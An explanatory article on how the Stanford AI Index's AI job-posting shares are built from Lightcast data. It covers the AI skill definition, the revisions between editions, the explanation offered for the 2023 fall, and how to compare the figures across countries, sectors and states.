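# Lightcast job-posting data in the Stanford AI Index: how the figures are made, read and cited

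## How a job posting comes to be counted as an AI job

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), with statistics on AI research, investment, policy, education and public opinion. Its chapter on the economy includes charts of employers' demand for AI skills, measured as the percentage of online job postings that mention at least one such skill. In 2025 the share was 2.56% in the United States and 4.69% in Singapore, the highest of the countries covered, according to the newest edition's chapter, Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026).

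HAI gets the postings from Lightcast, a company that sells labor-market data to employers, educators and governments. Lightcast has contributed since 2021, according to *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Lightcast's promotional page for the newest edition. The 2021 edition credits Burning Glass, which merged with its competitor Emsi that year. The merged company has called itself Lightcast since 2022, so the two names in old and new editions refer to the same supplier.

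Lightcast also decides which postings count as AI jobs. According to its *How Can We Understand AI?*, Lightcast's economists and researchers worked with industry experts to compile a list of qualifying skills (the AI skill list) as part of the work on the AI Index. A posting that mentions at least one skill on the list is an AI posting. The AI posting share is the percentage of all postings in a given place or sector and year that are AI postings.

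### From a web page to a percentage

Lightcast first scrapes job advertisements from the web. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains that the company builds a separate program, called a spider, for each job board or company website it accepts as a source. The spider visits the site regularly, more often if the listings change a lot, and copies the advertisements into a database.

Sources differ on how many sites Lightcast covers. The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 51,000 online job sites, the same number as the *Economy* chapter of the previous edition (Kariuki, 2025). Lightcast's methodology page gives over 220,000 "current and historical" sources worldwide. Part of the gap is probably due to the "historical" sources, which would include job boards that have closed, but neither the appendix nor the methodology page breaks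 its number down. The 51,000 figure may also be out of date, since the 2026 edition changed "millions of job postings" to "billions" in the same paragraph but left the number of sites unchanged.

Most of the advertisements the spiders collect are duplicates, and Lightcast discards up to 80% of what they collect. The spiders skip advertisements they have already copied from the same site. The company then compares job title, employer and location across sites, and treats any match within 60 days as the same posting. After 60 days, it counts a repeated advertisement as a new posting. In Lightcast's example, a job that Google advertises every day for a year on different sites would count six times. A vacancy that takes a year to fill can therefore count several times as much as one that takes a month. If AI roles take longer to fill than warehouse jobs, this raises the AI share of postings somewhat,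 though readers cannot tell by how much from the published figures. Lightcast also deletes about 1% of each month's data as junk, such as pyramid schemes, spam and jobs that require the worker to invest money.

Software then searches the remaining text for skills in Lightcast's taxonomy, which lists over 33,000. It looks for word sequences that match a skill's name, aliases, abbreviations or older names, and uses the surrounding words to resolve ambiguous terms such as "AWS", which can mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Each match gets a confidence score, and Lightcast sets a minimum accuracy for the matches it keeps. An average posting yields 13 skills.

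The AI skill list contains more than 300 of the 33,000 skills, and Lightcast divides it into ten clusters, including machine learning, robotics and generative AI. A posting counts as an AI posting if it contains at least one skill on the list. The AI posting share is the number of AI postings divided by the total number of postings.

A reader can run the arithmetic backwards to see the scale. California had 170,881 AI postings in 2025, which Stanford HAI gives as 17.18% of the US total. So:

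- 170,881 ÷ 0.1718 ≈ 995,000 AI postings in the United States
- 995,000 ÷ 0.0256 ≈ 39 million US postings of all kinds

Both totals are calculated from rounded percentages, not taken from the report, but other published figures support them. The counts on the chapter's map of states and Washington, D.C., add up to 994,372. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) gives 0.23% of the year's US postings as nearly 90,000, which again implies about 39 million in all.

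### One skill is enough

A job posting lists 13 skills on average, and it counts as an AI job if at least one of them is an AI skill. Our World in Data republishes the series as *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, with a note that the definition is broad.

The list is broad. Besides "deep learning", the 2025 version in Kariuki's chapter includes "interactive kiosk", "screen reader", "servomotor" and "remote sensing". A posting for a technician who repairs servomotors on a packaging line can therefore be counted as an AI job, as can one for a web tester who checks that pages work with the screen readers blind people use, or for a geographer who interprets satellite images. All four terms are still in the 2026 version, as is "Robot Framework", a software-testing tool listed in the robotics cluster.

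These oddities probably matter less than they seem to. "Servomotor" belongs to the robotics cluster, and postings with any robotics skill made up 0.08% of US postings in 2025. "Remote sensing" is in the autonomous driving cluster (0.14%), "screen reader" is in natural language processing (0.22%), and "interactive kiosk" has been in the AI agents cluster (0.23%) since the latest reshuffle. If all four clusters were removed, including the genuine AI jobs in them, AI jobs would still make up at least 1.89% of US postings.

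The most ordinary entry on the list, "artificial intelligence", is a bigger source of breadth. The cluster of general terms around it appears in 1.70% of US postings, far more than any other cluster. O'Kane, writing as Lightcast's director of research, notes in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* that this kind of definition can include both a software engineer who builds a machine learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT to help with copyediting. O'Kane also warns that employers may add AI terms to an advertisement because of hype.

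One known remedy is to sort AI skills into generic and specific ones and count a posting only if it has at least one specific skill, as O'Kane and colleagues did for a joint study with the OECD. The AI Index uses no such filter. LinkedIn, whose figures appear in the same chapter, is also stricter. It counts a member as AI talent only if the member lists two AI engineering skills or holds or has held an AI job.

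A much narrower definition produces a much smaller count from the same Lightcast data. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Rathinam and Kinoshita tried to count only jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems, such as designing, training, fine-tuning or deploying them. Experts first labeled 1,023 postings by hand, based on job titles and duties rather than listed skills alone. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rough labeling rules, which, for instance, include postings with the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" and exclude postings for attorneys. They applied the rules to 50,000 postings, trained a classifier on the result and ran it on every US posting since 2010. For 2025 it identified 331,445 postings, about 0.8% of the total and a third of the AI Index's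 count.

The classifier distinguishes between jobs whose postings share a vocabulary. It counted 94% of machine learning engineer postings as AI development jobs, but only 52% of data scientist postings. The machine learning engineer postings it excluded tended to be for jobs whose main duties were ordinary software development. When Rathinam and Kinoshita tested the classifier on 108 hand-labeled postings, 14% of those it flagged as AI development were not. The error rate could be quite different in the full data, where fewer than one posting in a hundred is for an AI development job, compared with 45 of the 108 in the test.

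Under CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, 80 million postings from 2010 to early 2026 count as AI postings, compared with 1.6 million under the new definition. This fiftyfold difference comes from the choice of definition alone, and the AI Index falls somewhere in between. The 2.56% figure is best read as the share of advertisements in which AI appears as a skill, at any level. It is a poor estimate of the share of jobs that consist of AI work.

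Magrini (2025), one of the two Lightcast employees who prepared the AI Index's method notes, concedes in the post *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* that some employers use AI buzzwords without a clear meaning, others think AI skills too common to mention, and others retrain their own staff and advertise nothing. Postings can therefore overstate or understate demand for AI skills. Magrini argues that they are still useful because they are timely, come straight from employers, and show which way demand is moving. Cybersecurity and green jobs appeared in postings well before they appeared in official statistics, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has used postings to study AI's effect on the labor market.

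That is a fair defense of the trend but a weaker one of the level. Even for the trend, it depends on employers wording their postings in roughly the same way over time, and they may not do so during a period of hype.

### The 99% claim

Lightcast claims in the method notes that its data capture over 99% of total US labor demand, "based on comparisons" with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). In that survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many positions they have open. The claim appears in the same words in the 2025 and 2026 editions, and neither gives the calculation.

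The notes describe a comparison of distributions, which can show that Lightcast's postings are spread across, say, industries in about the same proportions as the job openings in government data, but not that the database contains 99 of every 100 open jobs.

Totals are also hard to compare. JOLTS counts the positions open at one moment in the month, and Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global that there were fewer than 7.2 million in November 2025. Lightcast counts a whole year of advertisements, about 39 million. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how long the average job stays open and how many openings the average posting covers, and the method notes give neither.

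Lightcast's own writing gives another reason to doubt the 99% coverage figure. O'Kane wrote that coverage varies by industry and country, and that information technology firms are very likely to advertise online, while retailers may rely on a sign in the window. The method notes also mention these signs, along with union hiring halls, but 99% coverage would mean that only about one job in a hundred is advertised in such ways. Rathinam and Kinoshita, whose research depends on the data, make the weaker claim that the data are representative of US demand "particularly for high-skill occupations", citing Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021) and Deming and Kahn (2018).

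If coverage is good for software engineers and patchy for waiters, the AI share of postings overstates the AI share of all labor demand, because most of the missing jobs would count only toward the total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of US openings never go online and that none of those involve AI skills. Then an AI share of 2.56% of postings would be about 2% of all openings. O'Kane thinks that jobs which merely use AI tools may be less likely to appear online than jobs developing them, which would pull the share down somewhat. On balance, the share still seems more likely to be too high than too low.

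Even a dataset that covered every job advertisement would not cover every job. Lightcast tells its customers that postings and vacancies are not necessarily the same thing, and describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing". A single posting may cover ten openings, and the 60-day rule means that a vacancy may generate several postings. Employers may also advertise with no firm plan to hire, or fill a position by word of mouth without advertising.

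A job posting does not necessarily lead to a hire. Lightcast marks an advertisement as expired when the web page disappears or after 60 days at most, whether or not anyone got the job. The company does not always distinguish postings from hires in public. On its page about the 2026 edition, it says California, Texas and New York account for roughly a third of "all AI hiring" in the country, but its figures are counts of postings. For actual hiring, the AI Index uses LinkedIn's data on members who report a new employer.

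### Additions to the list

Lightcast updates the AI skill list each year. For the 2026 edition it added 24 skills and a tenth cluster, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence instead of only answering questions. Some skills in the new cluster were already on the 2025 list. "ChatGPT" and "LangGraph" moved from the generative AI cluster, and "chatbot" and "Amazon Alexa" moved from natural language processing. "Agentic AI", "AI agents" and "Cursor AI" are new.

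Moving a skill from one cluster to another doesn't change the AI posting share, because any skill on the list is enough for a posting to count as an AI job. Adding skills can raise the share. The ethics and governance cluster grew from four entries to eight, and one of the additions, "AI literacy", extends the list further beyond the skills of people who build AI systems.

A longer list can raise the counts for past years as well as the newest one, because every month Lightcast runs its current classifiers over all the raw postings it holds. When it introduced the skill "generative AI agents" in January 2025, it could also find the term in earlier years' advertisements. Changes to the software affect past years too, and Lightcast updated its skills classification on November 22, 2025, shortly before the 2026 edition. This method applies one list and one classifier to the whole series, but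 it also means that the figure for a past year is never final. Stanford HAI cautions in a footnote to the 2026 chapter that its historical counts may differ from those in earlier editions.

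## The US trend, the fall in 2023 and the revised figures

The AI share of US job postings fell in 2023, recovered in 2024 and rose steeply in 2025. The size of each change varies between editions, because Lightcast recalculates past years for each new one.

| Edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.0% | 1.62% | | |
| 2025 | | 1.4% | 1.79% | |
| 2026 | about 1.5% (calculated) | | about 1.65% (calculated) | 2.56% |

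The first row comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The second has the figures given by Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. For the third, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a chart with a line going back to 2014, but a number only for 2025. The other two entries follow from growth rates that Lightcast published alongside that edition. It put the 2025 share 55% above 2024 and 72% above 2022:

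- 2.56% ÷ 1.55 ≈ 1.65% for 2024
- 2.56% ÷ 1.72 ≈ 1.49% for 2022

The table starts with the 2024 edition because Lightcast slightly changed its method for that edition. Stanford HAI warned in a footnote that some of the numbers no longer matched the previous year's report.

### Lightcast's explanation for the fall

In the 2024 edition, the share falls by about a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.62%, in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI, Lightcast gives two reasons for the drop. Many of the top AI employers, such as Amazon, Deloitte, Capital One, the staffing firm Randstad and the health insurer Elevance Health, advertised fewer jobs of all kinds. Many companies also changed the mix of jobs they advertised. Amazon posted a higher share of jobs for delivery drivers, packers and mail room workers than in 2022, and a lower share for software developers and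 data scientists.

A change in the mix of job postings can lower the AI share even when the number of AI postings stays the same. Suppose a country has 10,000 job postings in a year and 200 of them ask for AI skills, which is 2.0%. The next year a retailer opens new warehouses and posts 2,500 extra advertisements for drivers and packers, while every other employer advertises as before. The share falls to 200 ÷ 12,500, or 1.6%.

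A cutback by a top AI employer can produce the same percentage. Suppose that a consulting firm places 1,000 of the original 10,000 postings, including 100 of the 200 AI postings, and then halves both its AI and its other postings. The national total falls to 9,500. The AI share is again 1.6%, but this time the number of AI postings has fallen by a quarter, from 200 to 150.

So Lightcast's explanation doesn't show whether demand for AI specialists fell. Extra postings for packers would not affect that demand, while a general cutback at Deloitte or Capital One would reduce it. Stanford HAI still headed its summary "Fewer AI jobs", a claim about the number of jobs, and supported it with percentages.

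### How well the explanation holds up

The sector figures in the 2024 edition offer a partial test. If Amazon's warehouses were behind the fall, it should be largest in retail, the sector to which statisticians usually assign Amazon. It was:

| Sector | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 1.06% | 0.48% | −55% |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 1.54% | 0.85% | −45% |
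| Transportation and warehousing | 0.65% | 0.48% | −26% |
| Manufacturing | 3.06% | 2.48% | −19% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.33% | 2.94% | −12% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 3.67% | 3.33% | −10% |
| Information | 4.81% | 4.63% | −4% |
| Educational services | 1.33% | 1.41% | +6% |
| Public administration | 0.79% | 1.49% | +89% |

The share barely changed in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and nearly doubled in public administration. A general loss of interest in AI skills would probably have caused large falls in the sectors where AI postings are most common.

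But retail is too small to explain the national figure by itself. The AI share of retail postings fell by 0.58 percentage points. Even if retailers placed a fifth of all US postings, which is only a guess, this would lower the national share by about 0.12 points, and it fell by nearly 0.4. A growing number of warehouse postings would dilute the national share further, though probably not enough to account for the rest of the fall.

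The explanation also does little to explain why the share fell by 19% in manufacturing and 45% in agriculture, since none of the five employers Lightcast named is a manufacturer or a farm. Agriculture may have too few AI postings for the change to mean much, but that is less likely for manufacturing. The share also fell in most of the other countries in the 2024 edition, and changes at a few large American employers can't easily explain all of those falls, even though some of those employers operate abroad.

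LinkedIn's measure of AI hiring in the United States rose in 2023, while Lightcast's figure for job postings fell. Each month LinkedIn divides the hiring rate for AI talent by the hiring rate for all its members and compares the result with a year earlier. It then averages the changes over 12 months. The 2024 edition reports an increase of 5.68% for the United States in 2023, which was too small for the country to appear in the chart of the top 15.

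A change in the mix of jobs could reconcile LinkedIn's ratio with the AI posting share, even though both compare AI with everything else. Drivers and packers are less likely than engineers to keep a LinkedIn profile, so a surge in warehouse hiring would lower the AI posting share but barely change LinkedIn's ratio. This fits Lightcast's account of Amazon.

However, LinkedIn's ratio doesn't show that demand for AI specialists held up, because it can rise when AI hiring falls, as long as other hiring falls further. An engineer who loses one job and finds another also counts as a hire. Many technology companies were cutting staff, so some of the extra AI hiring may have been of people who had been laid off.

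The best evidence of a real decline comes from a separate collection of postings. The *Indeed AI Jobs Tracker* (2023), from the job site's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, put the AI share of US job postings at 3.3% in March 2022 and 1.7% in August 2023. It linked the fall to a broader slowdown in the technology sector. A later Indeed Hiring Lab analysis reported that the share peaked in early 2022 and that hiring then declined for roles that used "traditional" AI, such as machine learning and statistical modeling.

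Indeed's fall of almost half is much bigger than Lightcast's fall of a fifth. The two are hard to compare because Indeed measured from a monthly peak, Lightcast compares whole years, and their keyword lists differ. Still, a problem in Lightcast's scraping or an update to its AI skill list could not have caused a fall in Indeed's data.

On this evidence, the fall came partly from a change in the mix of jobs and partly from a drop in job ads for machine learning and data specialists. How much each contributed is unknown. Lightcast's explanation covers both causes, but its best-known example, Amazon's drivers and packers, illustrates only the change in the mix.

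### From a guess to a cause

Stanford HAI states Lightcast's explanation more firmly in some parts of the 2024 edition than in others. In the main text, it writes that Lightcast "speculates" that these employers drove the decrease. In the highlights at the front of the same chapter, the decline "is attributed to" them. Five pages after the main-text passage, in a comment on the sector chart, Stanford HAI writes that the decrease "was related to" changes in hiring by several major employers, without naming Lightcast or presenting the explanation as speculation.

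Lightcast's own account is similar. Hatton (2024), in *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, quotes the passage from the AI Index but leaves out the words "Lightcast speculates that". Hatton calls the explanation "one potential explanation", but then writes that the company's experts looked into the matter and "found a likely answer". As evidence that demand wasn't really dropping, Hatton cites soaring investment in AI firms and strong earnings at Samsung. Neither has much to do with how many AI specialists American employers were trying to hire in 2023.

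A reader who starts from the highlights may therefore mistake Lightcast's hypothesis for an established cause. *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, repeats the explanation more carefully, in a footnote that keeps the word "speculates". The footnote cites the AI Index, so it adds no independent support.

### The recovery

According to Kariuki, the US share rose from 1.4% in 2023 to 1.8% in 2024. The chart's more precise 2024 figure, 1.79%, makes the increase about 28%. Lightcast's promotional page for the same edition, *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025), gives a 20% rise in "demand for AI skills" between those years. That figure may measure something other than the share, such as the number of postings. Anyone quoting it should keep Lightcast's wording and not describe it as growth in the share.

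The increase in 2025 was much larger, 55% by Lightcast's figures, and occurred in every sector the AI Index covers. A change in advertising by a few big companies is therefore unlikely to explain it.

The recovery also involved different skills from the fall. Indeed Hiring Lab found that demand for generative AI skills started to push its tracker back up in mid-2023, and the tracker reached 4.2% at the end of 2025. In Lightcast's US data, the share of postings in the general "artificial intelligence" cluster nearly doubled in 2025. Many of the new AI postings may be for ordinary jobs that involve using AI. The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) found that most AI postings in the region's leading metropolitan areas listed only one to four AI skills, which it suggests is because employers often add such skills to broader roles.

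A share above its 2022 level therefore doesn't prove that the market for machine learning engineers has recovered. The share could pass its old peak with fewer ads for these engineers than before, if enough ads for marketing and finance jobs had started to mention AI.

### What the revisions changed

Each revision in the table lowered the US figure. The share for 2023 went from 1.62% to 1.4% within a year, the share for 2024 from 1.79% to about 1.65%, and the share for 2022 from 2.0% to about 1.5% over two years. The revision to the 2022 share is larger than the fall in 2023 that Lightcast set out to explain.

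Someone who collects each year's headline number will get the trend badly wrong. The headline numbers are 2.0% for 2022 and 1.79% for 2024, which suggests that the share was still 10% below its 2022 level in 2024. In the newest series, it rose 11%, from 1.49% in 2022 to about 1.65% in 2024. Growth from 2022 to 2025 is 28% if the 2022 figure comes from the 2024 edition, and 72% if both figures come from the newest series.

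In the 2026 edition's footnote on revised counts, Stanford HAI writes that year-over-year trends "remain consistent". This holds up fairly well for the United States, where the revisions changed the growth rates much less than the levels. The 2024 edition reports a fall of 19% for 2023, and the 2025 edition reports a rise of 28% for 2024. Compounded, these changes put 2024 about 4% above 2022. The newest series puts it 11% above, and rounding could account for much of the difference.

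The reason for the US revisions is less clear. For details, Stanford HAI links to a page where Lightcast describes new sources, better matching of postings to cities, and a new model for recognizing skills. But the page does little to explain the US revisions, because it is about the company's global data. Its table of changes by country has Belgium's postings up 40% for 2025 and Germany's up 20%, but doesn't include the United States. The new skills model is for documents in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, while nearly all US postings are in English.

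Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the AI share of US postings for 2023 fell by about 14%, but the counts for two individual AI skills rose slightly. The number of postings that mention "generative artificial intelligence" went from 15,410 to 15,741, and the number for large language models went from 4,669 to 4,956. These counts should have dropped if Lightcast had become stricter about what counts as an AI skill. The most likely explanation is that Lightcast added non-AI postings to the total, though these two skills make up only a small part of the list.

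The sector figures for 2023 support this. When the 15 figures in each edition are ranked from lowest to highest, every figure in the 2025 edition is higher than the one at the same rank in the 2024 edition, with the top one going from 4.63% to 5.19%. Yet the national share fell, which can happen if the enlarged total has more postings from sectors with little AI, or more postings that Lightcast couldn't assign to any sector.

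State figures in the same edition also gave reason to doubt the 1.62% when it first appeared. California's share was 1.60%, and only seven states and Washington, D.C., were above the national figure. Dividing each state's number of AI postings by its AI share gives its total number of postings. Together, the states and D.C. had about 461,000 AI postings out of 39 million, or 1.17%. The national and state charts may have used different sets of postings. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 2.45%, much closer to the printed 2.56%.

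### The Atlanta Fed's series

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has made its own calculation from Lightcast's postings. Galeano and colleagues checked 427.6 million US postings from 2010 to 2024 against a list of 349 AI skills. They took 294 of the skills from two categories in Lightcast's taxonomy and picked the other 55 themselves, including Apache Spark, a data-processing program that developers often use for machine learning. As in the AI Index, a posting counts if it mentions at least one skill on the list.

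| Year | AI share, Atlanta Fed |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.5% |
| 2015 | 0.7% |
| 2018 | 1.4% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 1.3% |
| 2021 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 1.7% |

The series uses the same list and method throughout, so its ups and downs can't come from switching between editions. It falls by about a fifth in 2023, as in the 2024 edition, and rises by 31% in 2024, close to the 28% in the 2025 edition. Its 2022 level is much closer to that of the newest AI Index series (about 1.5%) than to the original 2.0%. Its 2024 level is slightly higher than its 2022 level, so the share had probably recovered by 2024, as the newest series shows.

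The fall in 2023 looks less exceptional over a longer period, because the share also fell in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and was back at its 2019 level in 2021. Most of the growth before ChatGPT came between 2016 and 2019, when the share nearly doubled from 0.8%.

The Atlanta Fed's figures can be used to check the AI skill list and the revisions, but not Lightcast's coverage, because the postings come from the same database. The figures are also hard to compare across the Atlanta Fed's own publications. *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) covers postings only up to August 2024 and uses a narrower skill list than Galeano and colleagues. The Atlanta Fed's study of the Southeast gives a national average of 3% as of December 2025. The increase of about 75% from the 1.7% for 2024 may not reflect a year's growth, because the two figures come from separate calculations and the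 3% may describe a single month at the end of a year of rapid growth.

### How large the fall was in the newest series

Lightcast's growth rates for the 2026 edition skip 2023, so they don't give the size of that year's fall. It can be estimated by working backwards from 2024, since growth rates have changed less than levels. If the share rose by 28% in 2024, as in the 2025 edition, then a share of 1.65% in 2024 implies about 1.29% in 2023, a fall of around 13% from 1.49%. The fall would be around 15% using the Atlanta Fed's growth rate of 31%, and 8% using Lightcast's 20%, if that figure does refer to the share.

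These figures are rough, but all are smaller than the 19% in the 2024 edition. They suggest a drop of one or two tenths of a percentage point, compared with nearly four tenths originally. For more exact figures, Our World in Data has a downloadable copy of the 2026 edition's series, with yearly values from 2014 to 2025, and an archived page for the 2025 edition's series, which ends in 2024.

A comparison across years is safest when every figure comes from one edition, preferably the newest. A figure for a single year also needs its edition, as in "1.4% in 2023, according to the 2025 edition", so that the statement remains correct after the next revision.

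## Comparing countries, sectors, states and skills

The AI Index breaks Lightcast's postings down by country, sector, state and skill. The charts look alike, but their percentages have different bases:

| Chart | Example for 2025 | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Singapore, 4.69% | all postings in Singapore |
| US sectors | Information, 13.22% | all US postings in the information sector |
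| AI share of a state's postings | California, 4.26% | all postings in California |
| State's share of US AI postings | California, 17.18% | all AI postings in the United States |
| Skill clusters | Generative AI, 0.41% | all US postings |
| Single generative AI skills | "Generative artificial intelligence", 62.62% | all mentions of generative AI skills |

The last row differs from the chart's label, which wrongly gives the base as AI postings. This error has led both Stanford HAI and Lightcast to report falls in demand that didn't happen.

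### Countries

Each country's figure is a percentage of its own job postings, so a small country can outrank a large one. The table shows the 2025 figures from Stanford HAI next to the 2024 figures Kariuki published a year earlier.

| Country or territory | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) | Change between editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.27% | 4.69% | +43% |
| Hong Kong | 1.89% | 3.48% | +84% |
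| Luxembourg | 1.99% | 3.43% | +72% |
| Spain | 1.24% | 3.31% | +167% |
| Canada | 1.41% | 3.00% | +113% |
| Poland | not covered | 2.92% | |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.72% | 2.87% | +67% |
| Sweden | 1.31% | 2.77% | +111% |
| United States | 1.79% | 2.56% | +43% |
| Chile | 0.65% | 2.41% | +271% |
| United Kingdom | 1.26% | 1.93% | +53% |
| Australia | 1.14% | 1.78% | +56% |
| Switzerland | 1.37% | 1.59% | +16% |
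| Mexico | 0.73% | 1.38% | +89% |
| Belgium | 1.31% | 1.36% | +4% |
| Italy | 0.87% | 1.33% | +53% |
| Germany | 1.15% | 1.13% | −2% |
| Netherlands | 1.25% | 1.04% | −17% |
| France | 1.10% | 0.99% | −10% |
| Austria | 1.06% | 0.84% | −21% |
| New Zealand | 0.55% | 0.81% | +47% |
| Croatia | 0.13% | 0.38% | +192% |

The United States ranks ninth, though someone who reads only the summaries would probably guess fifth. Stanford HAI's text and Lightcast's "Four Takeaways" both list Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Spain and then the United States. They omit Canada, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden, which rank between Spain and the United States. Lightcast's page also misprints Singapore's share as 4.769%.

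The US rank also depends on which other countries are in the chart. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI ranked the United States first of 14. A year later it ranked fourth of 21, behind Singapore, Luxembourg and Hong Kong, which were all new to the chart.

The current list, which Our World in Data also uses, has 22 countries and territories and leaves out China, India, Japan and Israel. India appears in Lightcast's table of recent changes in posting volume, so Lightcast does collect Indian postings. Israel has the highest concentration of AI talent in the LinkedIn data that Stanford HAI prints in the same chapter, so it might well rank near the top here too. Singapore ranks first among the countries in the chart, but not necessarily in the world.

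Singapore and Hong Kong are cities, and Lightcast suggests that their high shares, like that of Washington, D.C., reflect a concentration of AI jobs in urban areas. D.C.'s 6.18% and California's 4.26% are in some ways fairer comparisons for Singapore's 4.69% than the US average, which includes rural areas and small towns.

### Why Spain and Chile jumped

Spain's share rose from 1.24% to 3.31% between editions, and Chile's from 0.65% to 2.41%. Some of this is probably growth, but Lightcast also changed how it collects and reads postings. Its new skills model for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch took effect on November 22, 2025, and its new national-level sources on January 16, 2026.

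The 2026 edition almost certainly uses the new skills model, because Lightcast introduced it before the end of 2025, when the full year's data were not yet available. The edition probably includes the new sources too. Stanford HAI gives no extraction date, but the sources took effect about three months before the edition came out on April 13, 2026, and the footnote to the country figures links to Lightcast's notice about both changes.

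The new sources can't explain much of Spain's jump. Lightcast estimates that they added 20% to Spain's postings for 2025. Suppose Spain had 100,000 postings before the change, of which 1,240 were AI postings:

- Total after adding 20%: 120,000 postings
- AI postings needed for a share of 3.31%: about 3,970
- AI postings the new sources would have to supply: about 2,730 out of 20,000, or nearly 14%

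That would be a higher AI share than in the US information sector. The same calculation for Chile, where the new sources added 15%, also gives 14%. National sources are unlikely to have such a high share of AI jobs.

The new skills model is a more plausible explanation. In the three Spanish-speaking countries, the share rose by 89% to 271% between editions. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, where most postings are presumably in English, it rose by 43% to 56%. All four countries where it fell use German, French or Dutch. A model that finds more AI terms in Spanish and fewer in Dutch would produce a pattern like this.

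Other factors must also have affected the shares. The share more than doubled in Canada and Sweden, and nearly tripled in Croatia from a very low base, although English, Swedish and Croatian weren't among the languages Lightcast changed. The Dutch fall could also come from the new sources, which added 30% to the country's postings. If none of the extra postings mentioned AI, they alone would cut the Dutch share from 1.25% to 0.96%.

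LinkedIn's figures show little sign of a boom in AI jobs in Spain. According to Stanford HAI, the ratio of AI hiring to all hiring rose by 4.7% in Spain in 2025 and by 11.4% in the Netherlands, where the AI share of job postings fell between editions. Hiring isn't the same as advertising, but it would be odd for Spain's AI advertising to nearly triple while its AI hiring grew more slowly than in the Netherlands.

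If Spain's share had grown by 53% like Britain's, it would have reached 1.9%. The reported figure of 3.31% is 1.4 percentage points higher, which could reflect faster growth, better reading of Spanish advertisements, or both. Our World in Data's downloadable series can help separate these because it includes a 2024 value for Spain from the 2026 edition. The difference between that value and the earlier 1.24% is revision, and the change from it to 3.31% is growth in the newest series.

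More jumps of this kind are likely because Lightcast expects to extend the new model to other languages. That could move countries such as Poland and Sweden up or down the ranking even if what employers want stays the same.

### Sectors

The sector figures cover only the United States, and each is a percentage of the sector's own postings. The information sector had the highest share in 2025.

| Sector | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
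|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9.33% | 7.82% | 13.22% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 5.25% | 4.41% | 6.49% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.76% | 3.27% | 5.33% |
| Manufacturing | 3.75% | 3.35% | 4.66% |
| Management of companies | 1.92% | 1.62% | 3.28% |
| Educational services | 2.05% | 2.03% | 2.42% |
| Real estate | 1.21% | 1.08% | 2.08% |
| Retail trade | 1.16% | 1.04% | 1.67% |
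| Transportation and warehousing | 0.82% | 0.81% | 1.26% |

Lightcast revised down its 2024 figures for all 15 sectors. Growth in the information sector in 2025 was 69% according to Stanford HAI's newest figures, but 42% if the starting point is the 2024 figure of 9.33% in Kariuki's chapter.

The chart doesn't show how many postings each sector has, so a high percentage doesn't mean that most AI jobs are in that sector. If information companies placed 1 million postings in a year and retailers placed 8 million (made-up numbers), information companies would have about 132,000 AI postings at 13.22%, and retailers would have about 134,000 at 1.67%.

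The sector also refers to the employer's industry, not the occupation. A bank's posting for a machine learning engineer counts under finance, and a software company's posting for a salesperson who uses AI tools counts under information.

Growth rates can mislead when the starting point is low. The share in management of companies (mostly head offices and holding companies) doubled in 2025, but it rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 in the information sector. Stanford HAI names transportation and warehousing, real estate and education as evidence that AI is spreading beyond technology-driven industries. Education is a weak example because its share was already higher than in most sectors in 2024 and its growth of 19% was the second slowest of the 15 sectors.

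Stanford HAI also writes that demand rose in "all economic sectors". The standard US industry classification has 20 sectors, but the chart leaves out five: construction, health care, arts and entertainment, hotels and restaurants, and "other services" such as repair shops. Health care in particular is a large employer, so the chart doesn't show that AI has reached the whole economy.

### States

Stanford HAI prints two percentages for each state. One is the state's share of all US AI postings, which mainly reflects the size of its labor market. The other is the percentage of the state's own postings that are AI postings, which is comparable to the national figure of 2.56%.

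| State | AI postings, 2025 | State's share of US AI postings | AI share of the state's postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 170,881 | 17.18% | 4.26% |
| Texas | 80,547 | 8.10% | 2.38% |
| New York | 66,029 | 6.64% | 3.21% |
| Massachusetts | 39,272 | 3.95% | 3.41% |
| Florida | 39,257 | 3.95% | 1.58% |
| Washington | 39,119 | 3.93% | 4.03% |
| District of Columbia | 13,587 | 1.37% | 6.18% |
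| Delaware | 6,801 | 0.68% | 4.43% |

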